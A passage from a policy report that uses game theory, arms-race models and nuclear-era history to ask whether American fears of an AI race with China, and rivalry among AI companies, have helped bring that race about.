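Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it compared three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both do. He concluded that Britain should build, but never considered the possibility that neither country would. People who make the China argument often compare America racing with America holding back alone, and likewise leave out the possibility that both countries hold back.

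### Two chances in three

The assurance game from the start of the report can show how confident a country has to be in its rival's restraint before it holds back itself. A country gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races while its rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Let p be the chance, as the country sees it, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The country should hold back if 4p is more than 2 + p, that is, if p is more than two-thirds.

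| Chance that the rival holds back | Value of holding back | Value of racing (assurance game) | Value of racing (prisoner's dilemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80 per cent** | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| **Two-thirds** | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4 |
| **50 per cent** | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Suppose American and Chinese leaders each think there is an 80 per cent chance that the other side will hold back. Both hold back and get 4. Now suppose that some hostile speeches lower both estimates to 50 per cent. Both countries would still like mutual restraint best, but racing has become the better bet, so both race and get 2. Each then takes the other's racing as proof that it was right to be suspicious, and becomes more suspicious.

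In the prisoner's dilemma, racing ahead of a restrained rival is worth 5. If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, racing is worth 2 + 3p on average, which is always more than the 4p that restraint is worth. Hostile speeches can't cause this race, because both countries would have raced anyway. Anyone who says that talk of a race is self-fulfilling must therefore think the two countries are in something like an assurance game.

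*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone always becomes less secure. But the formula counts only relative strength and leaves out any disaster that would hurt both countries, which makes the conclusion almost automatic. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman include that danger and call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. A shared danger restrains only governments that believe in it, so each side's beliefs about AI can matter as much as its beliefs about its rival.

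Even in an assurance game, a change of belief often doesn't change what a government should do. If the threshold for restraint is two-thirds, a government whose estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back falls from 95 to 70 per cent should still hold back, and one whose estimate rises from 10 to 50 per cent should still race. The threshold also depends on how badly a country would suffer if it held back alone, which Jervis considered the strongest force behind the security dilemma. If holding back alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to a half. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, so a country with a comfortable lead can be more trusting than one that is barely ahead.

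### How a race can start when hardly anyone wants one

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that a little doubt can be enough to start an arms race. In the model, each government knows its own intentions but not the other's. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither side armed, but there is a small chance that the other government is determined to arm whatever happens.

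Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival government is determined to arm. Some very nervous governments will arm because of that chance. If another 10 per cent of governments are that nervous, the chance of facing an armed rival rises to 15 per cent, which is enough to make slightly calmer governments arm too. Every government can follow this reasoning, so each round of fear can set off another. If there are enough governments at each level of nervousness, all of them arm, even though each thinks it very unlikely that its rival was determined to arm.

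Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking can stop this, even if nobody can enforce a promise. The reason isn't obvious, because every government wants its rival to disarm and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In their solution, peaceful governments and determined ones both send a friendly message. Governments in between, which mainly want to match what their rival does, prefer to send a hostile one, because although it makes the rival more likely to arm, it removes their uncertainty about what the rival will do. A friendly message is therefore informative, because the governments in between don't send it. If determined governments are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

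Talking would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side will arm whatever the other says. It can also fail for other reasons, as it did in 1912, when Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany stop building battleships for a year and Germany refused. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could be useful even without a treaty, but only if neither government is already determined to race.

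More information can also make a race more dangerous, as Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is.

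In a model of two teams, each team's skill could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, each should choose precautions of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If everyone knows both teams' skill, the weaker team drops its precautions and the stronger team takes only as many as its lead allows. The lead averages one-third, so the chance of disaster rises to an average of about 67 per cent.

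In this example, information is harmful when it reveals a close race. A team that knows it is more than 0.5 ahead can take more precautions than it would if it didn't know. But a false report that the rival is close behind could make a leader just as careless as a true one.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a simple race and asked them to choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but increased their own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

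The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction came true. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Both patterns need a fresh test because the researchers found them only after their predictions had failed. The players were also responding to moves they had seen, so the experiment is better evidence of how a race might escalate than of whether talk could start one.

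### Three nuclear scares

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger. In 1942 the United States set up the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. That year German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept only a small research programme. American investigators found evidence of this in captured papers in November 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

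Fear of a German bomb was the main reason the United States had one by 1945, though it would probably have built one later anyway. The fear did not lead Germany to race, because the Germans did not know about the American project. Their leading physicists thought they were ahead until they heard about Hiroshima. The American project instead helped to start a race with the Soviet Union, which had spies inside it. The Soviets started a small bomb programme during the war and greatly expanded it after Hiroshima.

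After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to argue about whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. That October, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer unanimously opposed a crash programme. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build the bomb. They thought instruments could probably detect a test by any country that broke its word. Jervis explains that opponents of the crash programme believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

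In January 1950 President Harry Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead with an American one. They were right, since Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues had been working on one since 1948. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity. Truman's decision may still have hastened the race, because the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build the bomb less than a month after the announcement. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design in 1955. Nobody had asked Stalin to join a pledge not to build the bomb, so we can't be certain that he would have refused, but the belief that the Soviets would build it looks much more like an accurate prediction than a self-fulfilling one.

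The missile gap is a better example of a false belief. In August 1958 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy warned in his presidential campaign that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, after seeing new satellite photographs, the analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had four operational missiles, while the United States had several dozen.

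Kennedy's government later planned a force of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by the early 1970s it had more missiles than the United States. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

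The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had a huge missile force probably helped produce one. It did not start the race, since both countries were already building missiles. It was also not the only reason for the American build-up, which continued after officials knew the missile gap did not exist, partly because the Air Force and Congress wanted more missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had also encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

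### What American policy set off in China

People who say the AI race is self-fulfilling usually argue that American fears led to chip controls, that China saw the controls as a threat, and that it sped up its AI development in response. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each step and for similar claims about companies.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Fear of Chinese AI led to American chip controls** | Strong |
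| **Chinese leaders think the United States is trying to contain China** | Strong |
| **Chinese leaders think they are in a race to superintelligence** | Weak |
| **The controls hastened China's effort to make its own chips** | Strong |
| **American talk or controls made China pursue superintelligence** | Very weak |
| **Fear of Google led to the founding of OpenAI** | Strong |
| **OpenAI's success made Google hurry** | Strong |
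| **Fear of falling behind weakened Anthropic's pause pledge** | Strong |

In 2021 Eric Schmidt's national commission warned about Chinese AI and called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration announced broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced much of the work on the controls to a small group of officials, some of whom were worried about advanced AI. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at the commission. But the administration justified the controls mainly by pointing to China's armed forces and surveillance, and many officials became concerned about AGI only after ChatGPT appeared that November. Fear of Chinese AI contributed to the controls, but that fear was not only about losing a race to AGI.

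In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of trying to contain, encircle and suppress China. He was talking about much more than AI, but the accusation is strong evidence that he sees the United States as trying to hold China back.

There is less evidence about how American talk of an AI race affects Chinese debate. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. A self-fulfilling prophecy would look like this, but it is one person's remark, and someone who wanted guardrails might be quick to blame Washington for their absence.

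The controls affected China's chip policy. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Chinese companies also bought large amounts of foreign chipmaking equipment before the United States and its allies could restrict it further. Huawei turned to Chinese chip suppliers after American controls had largely cut it off from foreign ones by 2020. Many Chinese companies had preferred foreign chips because they were better, so the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers that years of government encouragement had failed to bring them.

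It is much harder to find a similar effect on China's attitude to superintelligence. In the five-year plan it published in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would probably require. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, but that is a forecast. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which suggests that it has not consistently acted as though it were in such a race either.

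Chinese progress strengthens the American belief in a race. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and the same day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety reporting. David Sacks then said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung" American companies. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal six months earlier, so R1 gave Sacks a new argument for a decision Trump had already made. Abiri thinks race rhetoric feeds on itself in this way, by justifying behaviour that makes both countries less secure. For AI, that cycle is easier to see in American politics than in Chinese policy.

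### "Someone other than Google"

The evidence is better for AI companies, partly because their founders wrote down their reasoning. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which they and others founded that December.

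Altman had good reason to think that Google might build advanced AI. In 2014 it had bought DeepMind, whose founders had set out to create AGI. But OpenAI gave Google a reason to hurry. Google had developed its own chatbot technology but had been cautious about releasing it, partly because chatbots made embarrassing mistakes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced a competing chatbot within about ten weeks and merged its two main AI laboratories the next spring. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance.

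Advanced AI might have arrived without OpenAI, but probably more slowly and with fewer companies competing to build it. So the founders' belief that AI was coming was reasonable, but their response to it helped create a race among American companies, many of which now say they cannot leave it.

Anthropic repeated the pattern when its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. According to Transformer, they were alarmed by how quickly OpenAI was moving. They thought that if powerful AI was coming anyway, developers who cared about safety should be among the leaders. At first, Anthropic tried not to speed up the competition. It had a version of its Claude chatbot in 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Its restraint did not prevent a race, and its later success gave OpenAI and Google another strong competitor.

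In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a form of conditional restraint, and the reasoning is much the same as in the assurance game, where holding back alone looks pointless if you expect your rivals to race.

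OpenAI had already changed its policy in April 2025 to say that it might relax some safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision publicly. Such a rule may be reasonable, since a company's precautions do less good if a competitor has released something just as dangerous. But if every company has one, a single careless developer can lead the others to lower their standards. The companies kept some restraint, as their pauses later in 2026 showed. There is also no clear evidence that Anthropic's new policy made its competitors less careful.

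### When the fear is right

China had its own reasons to invest in AI and chips. It set up its first chip fund in 2014, eight years before Biden's controls, and the 2024 fund was its third. Transformer dates American fears of an AI race to 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world, so those fears can't have caused the plan. AlphaGo may have mattered more. In March 2016 this Google DeepMind program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game with a long history in China. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the win had deeply impressed Chinese politicians. China also wants AI to help its economy grow as its population ages.

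Refusing to see a real race is also dangerous. In 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany build a fleet up to 35 per cent the size of Britain's. Baliga and Sjöström describe this as an attempt to test Hitler's intentions by trusting him, but he did not plan to keep his promises. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, said that Germany's enemies had left it alone while it was weak. Britain might have rearmed sooner if it had been more suspicious.

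The payoffs of the assurance game also give us some reason to act on suspicion. If we race against a rival who would have held back, we lose one point, getting 3 instead of 4. If we hold back against a rival who races, we lose two, getting 0 instead of 2. Biggs thinks differences like this help to explain why people act on rumours. A bank customer who withdraws money unnecessarily loses a little time, while one who wrongly ignores a warning may lose their whole deposit.

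But we lose just one point by racing unnecessarily only if China keeps holding back. If it responds by racing too, both countries fall from 4 to 2, and we lose as much from one mistake as from the other. A hawk who calls racing the safe choice has to assume that it won't change what China does, which is premise 1. Someone who isn't sure about premise 1 should include China's possible reaction when estimating the loss from racing.

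A government that is unsure whether China is racing can also begin with defensive precautions. It can protect its companies' models from theft, strengthen its computer networks against attack, and prepare to watch for signs of a secret project. These measures would be useful if China were racing and would give it little reason to start if it weren't. Chip controls are more provocative because they weaken China as well as making America safer.

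### Cause or accurate prediction?

Biggs suggests asking what would have happened if people had held a different belief and everything else had stayed the same. A bank that was already insolvent would have failed without the rumour. Likewise, if China was already committed to racing, it would have raced without the speeches and the controls. This test is hard to apply because an accurate prediction and a self-fulfilling one look the same once they have come true.

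Merton thought history sometimes provides a test of whether a belief is self-fulfilling. White trade unionists in the United States excluded black workers because they considered them strikebreakers. Many unemployed black workers did take strikers' jobs, but Merton argued that they did so because the unions had shut them out. When some unions began to admit them, strikebreaking by black workers in those industries almost disappeared.

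For China, the closest thing to such a test came when Washington loosened the chip controls. If the controls had been the main reason China was trying to make its own chips, permission to buy Nvidia's H200 should have weakened that effort, but China ordered few H200s. However, China may have learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers, and Washington tightened its restrictions again in November 2026.

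Another approach is to compare China's chip funding before and after the controls. China's first national chip fund, in 2014, was worth about 139 billion yuan, the second, in 2019, about 204 billion, and the third, in 2024, 344 billion. The second was 47 per cent larger than the first, while the Chinese economy grew by slightly more than that over the same five years. The third was almost 70 per cent larger than the second, while the economy grew by less than 40 per cent. China was therefore already spending heavily on chips before the controls, and seems to have increased its efforts after them. But three funds are too few to prove much, and the United States had begun restricting sales to Huawei before China announced the second.

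Records of what officials said to each other would be better evidence. If they showed that Chinese leaders had rejected larger AI projects and then approved them because of American speeches or controls, Werner's claim would be much stronger. If they showed that the leaders had already planned the same projects on the same timetable, the hawks would have been right to expect them. Such records can take decades to come out. Historians learned most of what they know about the Soviet hydrogen bomb only after the Soviet Union began to open up in the late 1980s, almost 40 years after Truman decided to pursue an American one.
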